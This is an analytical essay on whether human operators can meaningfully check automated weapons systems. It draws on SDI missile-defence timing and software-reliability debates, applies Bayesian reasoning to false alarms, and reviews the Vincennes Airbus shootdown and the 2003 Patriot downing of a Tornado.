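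Cost gives designers a strong reason to shorten the time a human has to decide. Stein and colleagues estimate that a defence against four fast-burning North Korean missiles would initially cost $16.5 billion with a release time of 15 seconds and $39.3 billion with 45 seconds. Each added second therefore costs roughly three-quarters of a billion dollars, before the yearly expense of replacing satellites, and the estimate assumes an interceptor price that they consider unrealistically low. According to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* (2026), the programme may do without orbiting interceptors if industry cannot supply them at an affordable price. Under that pressure, designers will find it hard to justify a 30-second pause that could double the size of the constellation.

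The attacker can also shorten the time available. Engineers could cut a solid-fuelled missile's burn to 60 seconds and lose less than a fifth of its payload, according to a report to the Fletcher study that Stein and colleagues cite. Interceptors launched at 58 seconds would then have two seconds to reach the missile before its burn ended.

### Could better technology give the time back?

Faster sensors could give the operator more time to decide. Williams and Dahlgren report estimates of the tracking delay that mostly range from 5 to 30 seconds, and they expect better infrared sensors and image processing to shorten detection as well. But section 224 does not require a designer to give the operator the seconds saved, and the designer could use them to buy fewer interceptors instead.

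The defence could also launch interceptors before it knows exactly where the missile is going. *Space-Based Missile Defense with Early Interceptor Launch Strategies* (Priedhorsky and Wells, 2026) simulates interceptors that launch as soon as the defence has identified a threat and correct their course as tracking improves. These interceptors would need engines with adjustable thrust. Launching early would let each one reach farther, so the defence could use fewer.

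If a person has to approve the early launch, they must decide before the exact course is known, and so with less evidence. If the computers launch the interceptors provisionally and a person can call them off in flight, that person might gain a minute or more to decide. But this would put the human on the loop rather than in it, which section 224 would probably forbid. Provisional launches would also use up interceptors on false alarms and might alarm an adversary who saw them.

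### Days or weeks of warning

Pentagon officials told the Monitor in 1988 that the 28-second figure was misleading because a commander would probably have seen signs of a coming attack for days or weeks, such as rising political tension or movements of conventional forces. They considered a complete surprise, with only seconds to react, highly unlikely. Delegating authority in advance to the system's commander during a crisis would also remove the need to find the President, explain the situation and wait for an answer, which would be nearly impossible in 28 seconds.

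This reply is partly right. A government with a week's warning could settle questions that do not depend on a particular launch, such as whether to fire at a lone missile or how to treat an announced space launch. It could consult its intelligence agencies and allies, and change its mind. The President might also reasonably delegate the defence while keeping control of nuclear retaliation, since an interceptor fired at nothing is much less dangerous than a nuclear missile.

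With advance warning, the defender could also gather better evidence. The SDI organisation planned to activate extra sensors in a crisis and launch others into position. Williams and Dahlgren cite estimates that airborne radar could detect a rising missile 10 to 15 seconds sooner than satellites, a large addition to a 28-second window. They suggest sending up defensive aircraft only when tension is high. But the radar's range is less than 1,000 kilometres, so it could help against North Korea but not against silos deep inside the Soviet Union.

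Tension changes how ready people are to believe an alarm, but it cannot show whether a particular flash is a missile. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the system gives a false alarm once in 100,000 hours on average and never misses an attack. In a calm period, when the chance of an attack in any given hour is one in ten million, an alarm has about a 1 per cent chance of being real. In a severe crisis, when the hourly chance is one in a thousand, the same alarm has about a 99 per cent chance.

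The commander is right to take the crisis into account, but the 99 per cent comes almost entirely from a political estimate that somebody made before the alarm sounded. If that estimate is a thousand times too high, the chance falls to about 9 per cent, and nothing on the display would reveal the error. A crisis might also produce more false alarms, because both sides would be moving and testing their forces. Stein and colleagues point out that a defence with a very short release time is easier to fool with cheap unarmed missiles, and an enemy might well use them to exhaust it.

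The Pentagon's reply also fails for an accidental or unauthorised launch, which could happen on a quiet day. Congress wanted missile defence to protect against a few such missiles from Russia or China, among other threats, in 1999, and this is one of the more plausible uses for a limited shield. Without a crisis, the President would have had no particular reason to delegate authority, so politicians might have had to give the go-ahead themselves. They would have had the same 28 seconds as the commander, including the time needed for a telephone call.

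Predelegation therefore lets the President consider at length whether the United States should fire if an attack comes, but it gives nobody more time to judge whether an attack has come. If the President's instructions are vague, the commander must interpret them within the 28 seconds. If they are precise, for example requiring the commander to fire whenever the system reports twenty launches from known silo fields, the commander only has to confirm that the system has reported them.

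## Why might the operator be unable to check the computer?

An operator whose only job is to confirm the computer's report would still be useful if they could tell a good report from a bad one. In *Man in Loop Can Only Be as Flawless as Computers*, Zimmerman argued that they would have no way to do so. The article appeared in the Los Angeles Times on 18 July 1988, fifteen days after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. Zimmerman, who directed a Carnegie Endowment project on SDI, pointed out that the Vincennes had a human in the loop, but by his account the captain simply accepted the computers' judgment and acted on it. The Navy had not yet finished its investigation, but the argument about SDI does not depend on this account of the accident.

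### The argument, step by step

Zimmerman was writing for newspaper readers and did not number his premises. They come to something like this:

1. The operator sees only processed data, in the form of displays and recommendations that the computers produce.
2. The operator has no other source. The target is thousands of kilometres away, beyond the curve of the Earth, and nobody can look at it.
3. The events that matter most will be ones that nobody foresaw, so the computers will sometimes be wrong about them.
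4. A person can check a machine's report only with information that does not come from the machine.
5. The operator therefore cannot check the report and can only ratify it.

The conclusion is what Zimmerman meant by calling the operator "captive to the computer".

SDI's own advisers gave good support to the premise about processed data. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), written by a computing panel for the SDI organisation, favoured a system shaped like a tree, with the sensors and weapons at the tips and the command authority at the root. Computers would compress the information at each step towards the root. A sensor might send up a set of measurements instead of an image. The person with the authority to fire would therefore see the most heavily processed data in the system. Zimmerman wrongly expected the computers to rely mostly on giant radars like those of the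 Vincennes, whereas the planned boost-phase defence relied on infrared satellites. But an infrared flash needs as much processing as a radar echo before a commander can interpret it.

The operator may have sources other than the computer, such as intelligence agencies, allied radars and telephones. The Office of Technology Assessment expected people to use outside information when they decided whether to put the system on alert. But the Pentagon's timeline allowed 28 seconds or less, which is too little time to consult any of these sources. Zimmerman's premise that the operator has no other source therefore depends on the time limit, and it would fail if the decision could wait ten minutes.

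Unforeseen events could lead the computer to make mistakes, so it would matter if the operator were unable to check it. Being captive to a computer that never made mistakes would do no harm. But the likelihood of unforeseen events does not show that the operator is unable to check the computer. Zimmerman wrote of an "absolute certainty" that the crucial events would be unanticipated, though his argument requires only that some of them would be.

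### How two captives could start a war

Zimmerman also described how two such operators might start a nuclear war between them. He assumed that the United States and the Soviet Union both had working defences in space.

1. Each side knows that an attacker would have to disable its defences first. The Americans therefore program their computers to treat any threat to those defences as hostile, and to err on the side of protection.
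2. The American computers misclassify something harmless. They might take a radio transmission from a Soviet satellite for the first shot against the American defences, or a Soviet missile test for the accidental launch of an armed missile.
3. The American operator has nothing to set against the report and releases the weapons. They fire at Soviet satellites, to make sure that American retaliatory missiles can get through.
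4. The Soviet computers report that the United States has begun an attack by destroying the Soviet shield.
5. The Soviet operator, who depends on computers just as heavily, accepts the report. One side or the other launches its nuclear missiles.

The American operator has received a false report, which a good independent sensor might expose. The Soviet operator's report is true: American weapons are destroying Soviet satellites, and a second sensor would only confirm it. The Soviet operator needs to know that the Americans fired by mistake, which no sensor can detect. A call from Washington might help if the Soviets believed it.

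Some of the links are weak. Zimmerman wrote that the United States would have to fire at Soviet satellites, but a President could choose to wait. A misread missile test would also be more likely to draw interceptors towards the missile than towards satellites. The Soviet shield was a distant prospect too, since the Office of Technology Assessment thought the Soviets were unlikely to put anti-missile interceptors in orbit in the 1990s.

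Simpler Soviet weapons could have created much the same danger. The Office thought the Soviets might instead deploy anti-satellite weapons, which would be easier to build. If such weapons shared space with an American shield, whichever side struck first might eliminate the other. The Office also found that the SDI organisation and its contractors had made no serious study of two comparable defences facing each other. If those defences used beam weapons, each would have to react within seconds, and the critical part of the battle could be over before anybody realised it had begun, in which case the operators would not even have time to ratify the computer's decisions.

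Section 224 covers fire against missiles in the boost or post-boost phase, so it might not apply to the decision that starts this chain, which is to shoot at a satellite. One command system would probably control both kinds of fire, but Congress did not write the rule with satellites in mind.

### The argument in odds

A standard formula, Bayes' rule, shows how much an operator should believe an alarm and how much a second source would add:

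posterior odds = prior odds × weight of the machine's alarm × weight of whatever else the operator knows, given the alarm

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a chance of 1 in 10,000 is odds of 1 to 9,999. The weight of a piece of evidence is the chance of seeing it during an attack divided by the chance of seeing it when there is no attack. A weight above 1 makes an attack more likely, a weight below 1 makes it less likely, and a weight of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The words "given the alarm" matter because the operator must use the further evidence to distinguish real attacks from false alarms, which is harder than distinguishing attacks from ordinary days.

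If the operator sees only the machine's output, the last factor is 1. Rechecking the display adds no information, and neither does a second screen fed by the same computer. Anyone could therefore calculate in advance what the operator ought to believe when the alarm sounds.

Suppose the chance of an attack today is 1 in 10,000, and the alarm sounds in 99 per cent of attacks and 0.1 per cent of quiet periods. The alarm is then 990 times as likely to sound in an attack as in a quiet period (0.99 / 0.001). If it sounds, the odds of an attack are 990 to 9,999, or a chance of about 9 per cent.

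If a second sensor also detects 99 per cent of attacks and is fully independent of the first, its confirmation has a weight of 100. But the same patch of bright cloud, say, may fool both sensors. If, half the time, whatever fools the first sensor also fools the second, the second will confirm slightly more than half of the first's false alarms, and its confirmation will have a weight of only about 2.

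| Situation | Evidence | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet day (prior 1 in 10,000) | Alarm alone | 9% |
| Quiet day | Alarm, and an independent sensor confirms | 91% |
| Quiet day | Alarm, and a sensor that shares half the faults confirms | 16% |
| Quiet day | Alarm, but an independent sensor sees nothing | 0.1% |
| Quiet day | Alarm, but a sensor that shares half the faults sees nothing | 0.2% |
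| Crisis (prior 1 in 10) | Alarm alone | 99% |
| Crisis | Alarm, but an independent sensor sees nothing | 53% |

When a second sensor shares faults with the first, its detecting an attack does little to confirm one, but its detecting nothing is still strong evidence against one. The flawed sensor detects nothing in about half of all false alarms, but in only one in a hundred real attacks. An operator can therefore justify refusing to fire with a much less reliable second source than would be needed to justify firing.

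### Refusing without a second sensor

On the quiet day, the operator sees only the alarm, and the last factor in the formula is 1, as Zimmerman supposed. Yet the chance of an attack is only 9 per cent, and an operator who knew this would have a good reason to refuse. That reason is the prior, the operator's knowledge that attacks are rare and that nothing in the news suggests one. This knowledge does not come from the machine, though it is not evidence about the flash on the screen. Zimmerman overlooked it, which is the biggest gap in his argument.

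A bias towards warning widens the gap. Zimmerman expected the Americans to program their computers to err on the side of protection. Such a computer gives more false alarms, so each alarm is weaker evidence of an attack. An operator who knows about the bias can allow for this.

This defence of the operator fails if the computer's calculation already includes the same background knowledge. Suppose the computer starts with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack and lights a lamp only when the evidence raises that chance to 90 per cent. The evidence would have to be about 90,000 times more likely during an attack than otherwise. An operator who saw the lamp and refused because attacks are rare would be counting their rarity twice.

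Suppose somebody set the same computer for a crisis, so that it starts from a 1 in 10 chance of an attack, and forgot to change it back. Evidence with a weight of only 81 is then enough to light the lamp, although on a quiet day that evidence leaves less than a 1 per cent chance of an attack. The lamp looks the same whether the operator should obey it or ignore it, so background knowledge is useful only to an operator who knows what the computer has assumed.

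In a crisis, the same knowledge favours firing. If the chance of attack was 1 in 10 before the computer's warning, it is still about even after an independent sensor detects nothing.

The appendix to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes the nuclear-command scholar Bruce Blair on how American warning officers at NORAD assessed missile warnings. They in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence about how likely an attack was. Positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence. In a tense period, intelligence would already have supplied one of them, so a false alarm from a single sensor could have been enough to produce high confidence.

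In a crisis, NORAD was also prepared to count the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack. This makes some sense, because an attacker might well blind the sensors first. But it means an operator who lost an independent check through an ordinary breakdown would have had more reason to fire, even though losing the check should have made them less certain of an attack.

False alarms in a crisis could be common. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) concluded from NORAD's data that a lengthy crisis would have about a 50% chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger a nuclear strike. The estimate assumes that governments would launch on warning, before any warhead landed, and is little help in judging how often a person would refuse. Barrett and colleagues found no past case of a mistaken warning of the most serious kind during a crisis between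 the United States and Russia, so their model allows the chance that leaders would launch in response to be anything from 0 to 1. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a paper from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, also cautions that the evidence for such probabilities may be thin and the figures therefore imprecise.

### Could anyone know how reliable the computer was?

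The example also assumes that the operator knows the alarm's error rate. If the alarm falsely sounded in 10 per cent of quiet periods during a crisis, instead of 0.1 per cent, an alarm would mean a 52 per cent chance of attack instead of 99 per cent. The display would look the same in both cases, so how far the operator should trust the alarm depends on how well its designers could test it. Computer scientists had been arguing since 1985 about how well such testing could be done.

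David Parnas, a computer scientist with more than eight years' experience of software for military aircraft, sat on the panel that became the Eastport Study Group. He resigned in June 1985 and sent eight short essays with his resignation letter. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the software SDI needed. He did not object to military work as such.

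Parnas began by contrasting software with older kinds of engineering. A slightly heavier lorry bends a well-designed bridge only slightly more, so engineers can test a few loads and trust the values in between. In software, a tiny change in the input can produce a completely different output, and a large program can be in far more states than anyone could test. Engineers therefore make software reliable by using it, finding the errors and fixing them. Parnas recalled that the Navy took programmers out to its ships by helicopter, and that debugging notes covered the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam.

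Only a nuclear war could have tested SDI under realistic conditions, and the war would have been over before the programmers could correct any errors it revealed. They also would not have known in advance what the enemy's missiles and decoys would look like, or which of their own satellites would survive.

Mathematical proof could not make up for the missing tests. The proofs Parnas had seen by 1985 were for programs well under 500 lines long. Proof methods have improved a great deal since, but Parnas also had an objection that does not depend on a program's length. A proof shows that a program meets its specification, which may itself be wrong or incomplete. The specification will probably not cover an event that nobody foresaw, so a program proved correct may still mishandle it. This supports Zimmerman's premise about unforeseen events better than the accident in the Gulf did.

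Zimmerman expected the computers to use artificial intelligence, which at the time often meant programs built from human experts' rules of thumb. Parnas distrusted these too, since programmers built them by trial and error and could not predict when they would fail. He also asked whether there were any experts to copy. If no human could reliably tell warheads from decoys in space, programmers had no expert's rules to write down, and the operator would also have struggled to spot the program's mistakes.

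The computer scientist John McCarthy (1985) replied in *Statement on SDI for RISKS* that no principle of computer science rules out writing and debugging a program for any particular task. This is true but does not answer Parnas, because even if someone wrote a perfect program for SDI, nobody would know that it was perfect. Parnas (1986) argued in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* that a country that could not trust its shield could not give up deterrence.

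The Eastport group, chaired by Danny Cohen, was more hopeful. It agreed that software was running into "inflexible limits" of complexity and reliability, and that a full-scale test was impossible short of a war. But it thought that most of the difficulty came from coordinating thousands of satellites, and that a different design would make the task manageable. If each small group of weapons could fight largely by itself, engineers could test one group and infer how the rest would perform, much as they judge a force of nuclear missiles by firing a few. The Eastport group estimated the benefit of tight coordination at only about 20 per cent, so a decentralised defence could make up the loss with a fifth more interceptors. The Office of Technology Assessment said that the analysis behind this figure was not available.

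The disagreement was partly about what SDI was for. Adams's 1990 Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, explains that Parnas took Reagan's aim of making nuclear weapons obsolete literally, while Cohen would have counted any progress towards a missile defence as a major accomplishment. Software that stopped half of an attack would have failed by Parnas's standard but might have satisfied Cohen's.

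Decentralisation would probably have made the shield sturdier, but it would not have given the operator a better way to check the computer. The Eastport group kept the overall assessment of the situation, and the authority to act on it, at the centre. The comparison with nuclear missiles also holds only if the parts fail independently. Satellites that run the same program will make the same mistake about the same event, even though a broken sensor on one does not break the sensor on the next. If a thousand satellites report an attack because of a shared error, their reports provide almost no more evidence than the first one alone.

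Supporters also trusted simulation. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989) argued that a program cannot distinguish a simulated attack from a real one, so the Pentagon could test it on the ground against every kind of attack. The paper cited Delta 180, a 1986 experiment in which about a million lines of code worked perfectly the first time. It estimated that the program for each Brilliant Pebbles interceptor would have 100,000 to 200,000 lines.

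This reply is right about the program, but the people who write the simulation can include only what they have thought of. The Office of Technology Assessment doubted that they could get realistic data on mass launches, nuclear explosions in space or the enemy's countermeasures. It also cited a letter to Congress in which engineers at AT&T Bell Laboratories wrote that new software in the telephone network had about one error per thousand lines, even after extensive testing and simulation. At that rate, every interceptor would have carried the same 100 to 200 errors.

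In its May 1988 study, the Office found a "significant probability" that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. It defined catastrophic failure as a drop in performance of 90 per cent or more, so a defence designed to stop 10,000 warheads would stop at most 1,000. The Office gave no figure for the probability, saying only that it was large enough to take seriously, and the Heritage Foundation fairly objected that the press had misread the finding as a prediction of failure.

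The Office listed seven things that lead people to trust a large system, such as long use, a predictable environment and failures with limited consequences. The telephone network had all seven, but SDI lacked five, and nobody could yet judge the other two. The SDI organisation replied that the problems were manageable and that the armed forces had deployed other systems without complete testing, including Aegis, the system aboard the Vincennes.

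The Office's finding was mainly about a shield that fails to stop an attack. An operator could do little about that, because refusing to fire would not make the interceptors work. Zimmerman was more worried about false alarms, which engineers can study in peacetime because the warning sensors would run every day. But they would need about 3,000 quiet days without a false alarm, or more than eight years, to be 95 per cent confident that the daily rate was below 0.1 per cent. Any important change to the software would cast doubt on the earlier results. The record would also cover only quiet days, though the operator would most need to know the error rate in a crisis.

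### How bad is a mistaken launch?

Supporters of SDI also answered Zimmerman by arguing that a mistaken defensive launch would do little harm. The Heritage Foundation pointed out that Brilliant Pebbles would carry no explosives and that interceptors without heat shields would burn up in the atmosphere. The Eastport group agreed that none of the proposed space weapons could damage the Earth's surface, and suggested that a purely defensive force might not need as much human control as an offensive one. The argument is convincing as physics, since an interceptor launched without a real target would probably hit nothing, whereas a nuclear missile launched by mistake could kill hundreds of thousands of people.

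The difference affects how sure the operator needs to be. Firing makes sense when the odds of an attack are greater than

harm done by firing at nothing / harm that firing would prevent in a real attack

On the quiet day in the example, the odds of a real attack after an alarm are about 1 to 10. The operator should fire if stopping a real attack would prevent more than ten times the harm a mistaken launch would do. If the interceptors might save a city and a mistake would waste only the interceptors, the operator should plainly fire. But a retaliatory nuclear strike might destroy cities by mistake and save few or none, so even a 91 per cent chance of attack is far too low to justify one.

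Supporters of this reply concede more to Zimmerman than they may have noticed. If mistaken launches do little harm, the operator should approve nearly every alarm, even one that is probably false. The operator is then only ratifying the computer's decision, which adds little except delay, and delay leaves fewer interceptors usable.

Mistaken launches may do serious harm. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that an unsafe system could accidentally destroy a satellite, a space station or a shuttle. The computers could also mistake a rocket carrying a crew into orbit for a missile, since both have bright, rising boosters, and an interceptor that hit the rocket would kill everyone aboard. If the computers mistook a Soviet test for an attack, the interceptors would destroy a Soviet missile, and the Soviet government would want an explanation.

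Most of the potential harm from a mistaken launch would come from the other side's response, which depends on the state of relations. On a quiet day the Soviet government might have accepted an apology for a lost satellite. In a crisis, when an alarm is also most believable, it might have taken the loss for the start of a war, as in Zimmerman's chain. With a prior of 1 in 10, the odds that the attack is real are 110 to 1 after the alarm, so refusing makes sense only if a mistaken launch would do more than 110 times the harm that firing could prevent. That could be true if the alarm concerns a single missile and a mistake could start a full nuclear exchange. An operator might then be right to refuse even when 99 per cent sure of an attack, but would have to judge how Moscow would react without any help from the display.

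## What went wrong when air-defence crews relied on computers?

The Navy's investigation into the loss of Iran Air Flight 655 found that the computers on the Vincennes had correctly recorded the airliner's climb and civilian code, but that members of the crew told the captain it was a diving fighter. Zimmerman, whose article appeared a month before the Pentagon released the investigation, had attributed the loss to a computer's mistake that the captain accepted. A better example of an operator deferring to a computer came in 2003, when an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that the battery's computer had classified as a missile.

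### Seven minutes over the Gulf

In July 1988 the Vincennes, a cruiser equipped with Aegis, was helping to protect shipping in the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. After Iraq attacked another American warship, the USS Stark, by mistake in May 1987, the Navy had told its captains that they need not wait for an attacker to shoot first. On the morning of 3 July the Vincennes and a frigate, the USS Elmer Montgomery, were firing at Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off for Dubai.

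The Airbus took off at 06:47 Greenwich time, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. Iran had moved at least one F-14 fighter there on 25 June, and on each of the two mornings before the flight an F-14 had flown a patrol starting at 07:00. American intelligence had also warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend, so the ship's crew had good reason to expect an F-14.

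The crew could check the aircraft's transponder, a radio that answers queries from a ship or control tower with a numeric code. Civilian and military aircraft both answer in a format called Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The crew had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used the Mode II code 1100.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team reconstructed the flight from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. The table compares the tapes with the testimony, using the timeline in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Times are in Greenwich time, and distances are in nautical miles from the Vincennes.

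| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft at 47 miles and 900 feet, Mode III code 6760 | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | About 4,000 feet | The ship sends its first radio warning and gets no answer |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, Mode III only | The identification supervisor reports Mode II code 1100 and a possible F-14 |
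| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Captain Rogers tells headquarters he intends to fire at 20 miles; an officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Rogers holds fire; warnings continue |
| 06:53 | 14 miles, 12,000 feet, 382 knots | An operator begins to report falling altitude |
| 06:54:05 | Just under 12 miles, more than 12,300 feet, about 380 knots | Rogers turns the firing key |
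| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

When Rogers fired, he had known of a possible threat for less than four minutes and had spent most of that time on the gunboats. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed, and the ship turned so hard to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information centre, where Rogers was directing the fight. Officers had told him that the aircraft was an F-14, that it was ignoring warnings, and that it was descending and gaining speed as it closed on the ship. He believed that his missiles would become less effective inside ten miles, and an Iranian fighter could launch a Maverick missile from 13 miles.

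Some of his information was correct. The aircraft was coming towards him, it had not answered, and it was three to four miles off the centre line of its air corridor, though still well inside it. But these facts did little to distinguish an airliner from a fighter. The task force had briefed its ships that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military distress frequency. They might answer on the civilian one, but the pilot was probably too busy with the climb to monitor it, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. The recorded speed of 380 knots did not help much either, because it was close to the normal climbing speed of an Airbus and within the speed range of an F-14 on patrol. The altitude was more useful, because a steady climb fits an airliner leaving an airport much better than an attack on a ship.

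### Two false reports

The F-14 identification probably came from a real signal sent by another aircraft. To query a transponder, the identification supervisor placed an electronic marker over the area he wanted to check. As the Airbus took off, he put the marker over Bandar Abbas and selected the Airbus on his screen. The marker did not follow the selected aircraft, and he left it over the airfield for almost 90 seconds. The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have answered. The main Aegis computer, which matched each code to a particular aircraft, never recorded a Mode II reply from the Airbus.

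According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor also checked an airline schedule but reported no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and the times were in a different zone. After that, the label was hard to remove. When an officer suggested that the aircraft could be commercial, the captain raised his hand in acknowledgement, but nobody followed up.

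The altitude report is harder to explain. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed information about aircraft to the senior officers, began calling out a falling altitude when the Airbus was about 15 miles away. His own console would have shown the aircraft climbing. Fogarty suggested that he might have confused altitude with range, which was falling, or that he might have called out only the range and others mistook it for altitude. The list of circuits the ship was recording does not include the internal one he used, so testimony is the only evidence for the timing and wording of his reports.

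Some of that testimony was certainly wrong. Several sailors remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet around the time of the launch. The Airbus did pass through that height, but 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell towards the sea. The sailors had apparently seen a real reading but misremembered when. The same figure went into the ship's report to headquarters that day. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first told the public that the aircraft had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its normal corridor. When Zimmerman wrote, the official account still described the aircraft as behaving like a fighter.

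### Stress, expectation and display

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist why the crew's memories differed so much from the tapes. They proposed "scenario fulfillment": once the coordinator was convinced that an F-14 was attacking, he unconsciously changed the evidence to fit. This is plausible, but the specialists arrived after the hearings had ended and already knew the outcome of the error they were explaining. In a National Academies publication, the psychologist Wickens also thinks that stress may have contributed, and compares the case with the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor.

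Even under stress, the crew would not have given Captain Rogers a wrong altitude if somebody had checked it. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him, where that officer also had to handle radio reports to headquarters. This left an inexperienced officer in the post normally responsible for the ship's air defence. The coordinator thought this officer weak and took the lead himself, repeating his reports whenever the circuit was free and shouting towards the end. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, concluded that the change had removed a double check.

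The officer beside Rogers could still have looked at the console in front of him, where, Crist wrote, a quick glance would have shown the altitude rising. The officer said he had relied on people he trusted: "I had no reason to doubt them". The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* names a Commander Lustig as at fault for not adequately verifying what he told the captain.

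The display made officers less likely to check the aircraft's altitude, which was the most useful information available. Four large screens showed each aircraft's position, course and label, but they could not show its altitude. To find that, an officer had to select the aircraft and read a number off a smaller display. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, he had to look twice or remember an earlier reading. The most misleading information, the label "F-14", was on the large screens where everyone could see it.

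Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a transponder marker that would follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. These changes are sensible, and they qualify the finding that Aegis had "performed as designed", because the computers had the right altitude but the designers had not put it where the captain would see it.

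### Did the computer judge the aircraft hostile?

Crowe rejected the idea. In his endorsement of the US Department of Defense report, he pointed out that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and left that to people. The system automatically labelled aircraft as assumed enemies only if they were flying at 1,150 knots or more, about three times the speed of the Airbus. The first hostile label came from a standing order for crews to treat every aircraft from Iran as "unknown, assumed enemy". Crist said he would have that order corrected.

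The crew also does not seem to have been obeying a machine in the final minutes. The computer rejected more than twenty requests to assign a missile-guidance radar because the inexperienced air-defence officer had not finished authorising the attack. He kept pressing the wrong buttons, and the console kept prompting him to select a weapon. He found the right button three seconds after Rogers had turned the key.

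Fogarty even concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer for tactical information. This is the most damaging finding for Zimmerman's account of the accident, but it does not show that a fully automatic Aegis would have held fire. The computer also contained the label "assumed enemy", and it had no rule for treating a climbing aircraft with a civilian code as safe.

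The reviewers disagreed about whether correct reports would have saved the aircraft. Crowe thought they would not have, because even without the F-14 label, an unidentified aircraft would still have been closing on a ship in combat. He added that a fighter could send a civilian code as a disguise and, even at 13,000 feet, could have attacked within the next nine miles. Crist thought the report of a descent "may have been pivotal".

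Crist's view seems more likely. Rogers already believed the aircraft was an F-14 when it was 20 miles away, but he held his fire, partly because his sensors detected no radar signals from it. Over the next eight miles, the new evidence was the reported descent and the shrinking distance. The distance alone might have led him to fire, so nobody can be sure, but a correct report that the aircraft was climbing would at least have given him a reason to keep waiting.

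Rogers might also have had more time. According to a critical case study published by the U.S. Naval Institute, he created much of the pressure himself by pursuing the gunboats at high speed for half an hour. The ship's data showed that the boats turned towards him only after he had received permission to fire on them. If so, the lack of time for judgment at 06:54 resulted partly from decisions he had made earlier, when he was not short of time.

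### The view from the Sides

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, tracked the Airbus with its own radar and could query the aircraft's transponder. A data link, Link 11, also exchanged information automatically between the two ships' computers. The captain of the Sides, David Carlson, later gave a long account of that morning for the U.S. Naval Institute case study. According to the study, he had virtually the same information as Rogers. While the coordinator on the Vincennes was reporting a descent, that ship's computers were sending the correct, rising altitude over the link.

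Carlson started with the Vincennes's identification of the aircraft as an F-14, which his officers passed on to him. He saw that it was at about 3,000 feet and 350 knots, asked whether it was emitting radar signals, and learned that it was not. He then had his crew point a missile-guidance radar at it, which usually made Iranian military aircraft turn back, but this one kept approaching and climbing.

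He decided that the aircraft was no threat. It was climbing and rather slow, it was not using radar, and it was in the middle of his missiles' range. He also knew of no case in which an F-14 had attacked a ship. He did not need to know that it was an airliner to reach this conclusion. He accepted that it was an F-14, but judged that it was not behaving as an attacking F-14 probably would.

When Carlson heard Rogers announce that he would fire, he went through his own reasons again and began to doubt them. The Vincennes had Aegis and an intelligence team, so he thought that Rogers "must know something I don't know" and said nothing. Some of Carlson's sailors had meanwhile recognised the code as that of a commercial flight. One of them told the investigation that he and a colleague had reported this to the officer in charge of tactics, who did not remember hearing it. Carlson later said that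 if he had questioned the F-14 label and his men had spoken up, he might have called Rogers.

The comparison is limited because nobody was shooting at the Sides, and the aircraft was going to pass to one side of it while flying almost directly at the Vincennes. Carlson also gave his long account four years later, when he had become a public critic of Rogers. The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* describes an article in which he complained of the cruiser's lack of restraint. But the July 1988 investigation had already recorded his judgment that the aircraft was no threat, with much the same reasons.

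The example of the Sides therefore undermines the claim that an operator can only approve what a computer presents. Carlson used sensor data and general knowledge to reach a different conclusion from the one he was given. But his case also shows how easily someone can give up a good independent judgment. He assumed that the better-equipped ship had better information, when its crew had the same information and were misreporting it.

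### A Tornado that looked like a missile

The Patriot case of 2003 is closer to what Zimmerman had in mind. Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq, two British Tornado bombers were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait early on 23 March, local time. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its system began to track the second Tornado. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the crew's radar display showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly at them. The crew sent a transponder query, got no reply and fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

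The computer misclassified a Tornado descending towards its base as an anti-radiation missile. An article in the Australian Army's The Cove explains that the computer's criteria were very broad because its designers had programmed it to recognise such missiles from all over the world. Narrower criteria, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have, might have excluded the Tornado.

The air-defence crew's other evidence was poor. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the Tornado's transponder had probably lost power, although it appeared to the aircraft's crew to be working. The air-defence system already counted the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so an operator who took the silence as independent confirmation of the missile symbol would have been counting the same evidence twice.

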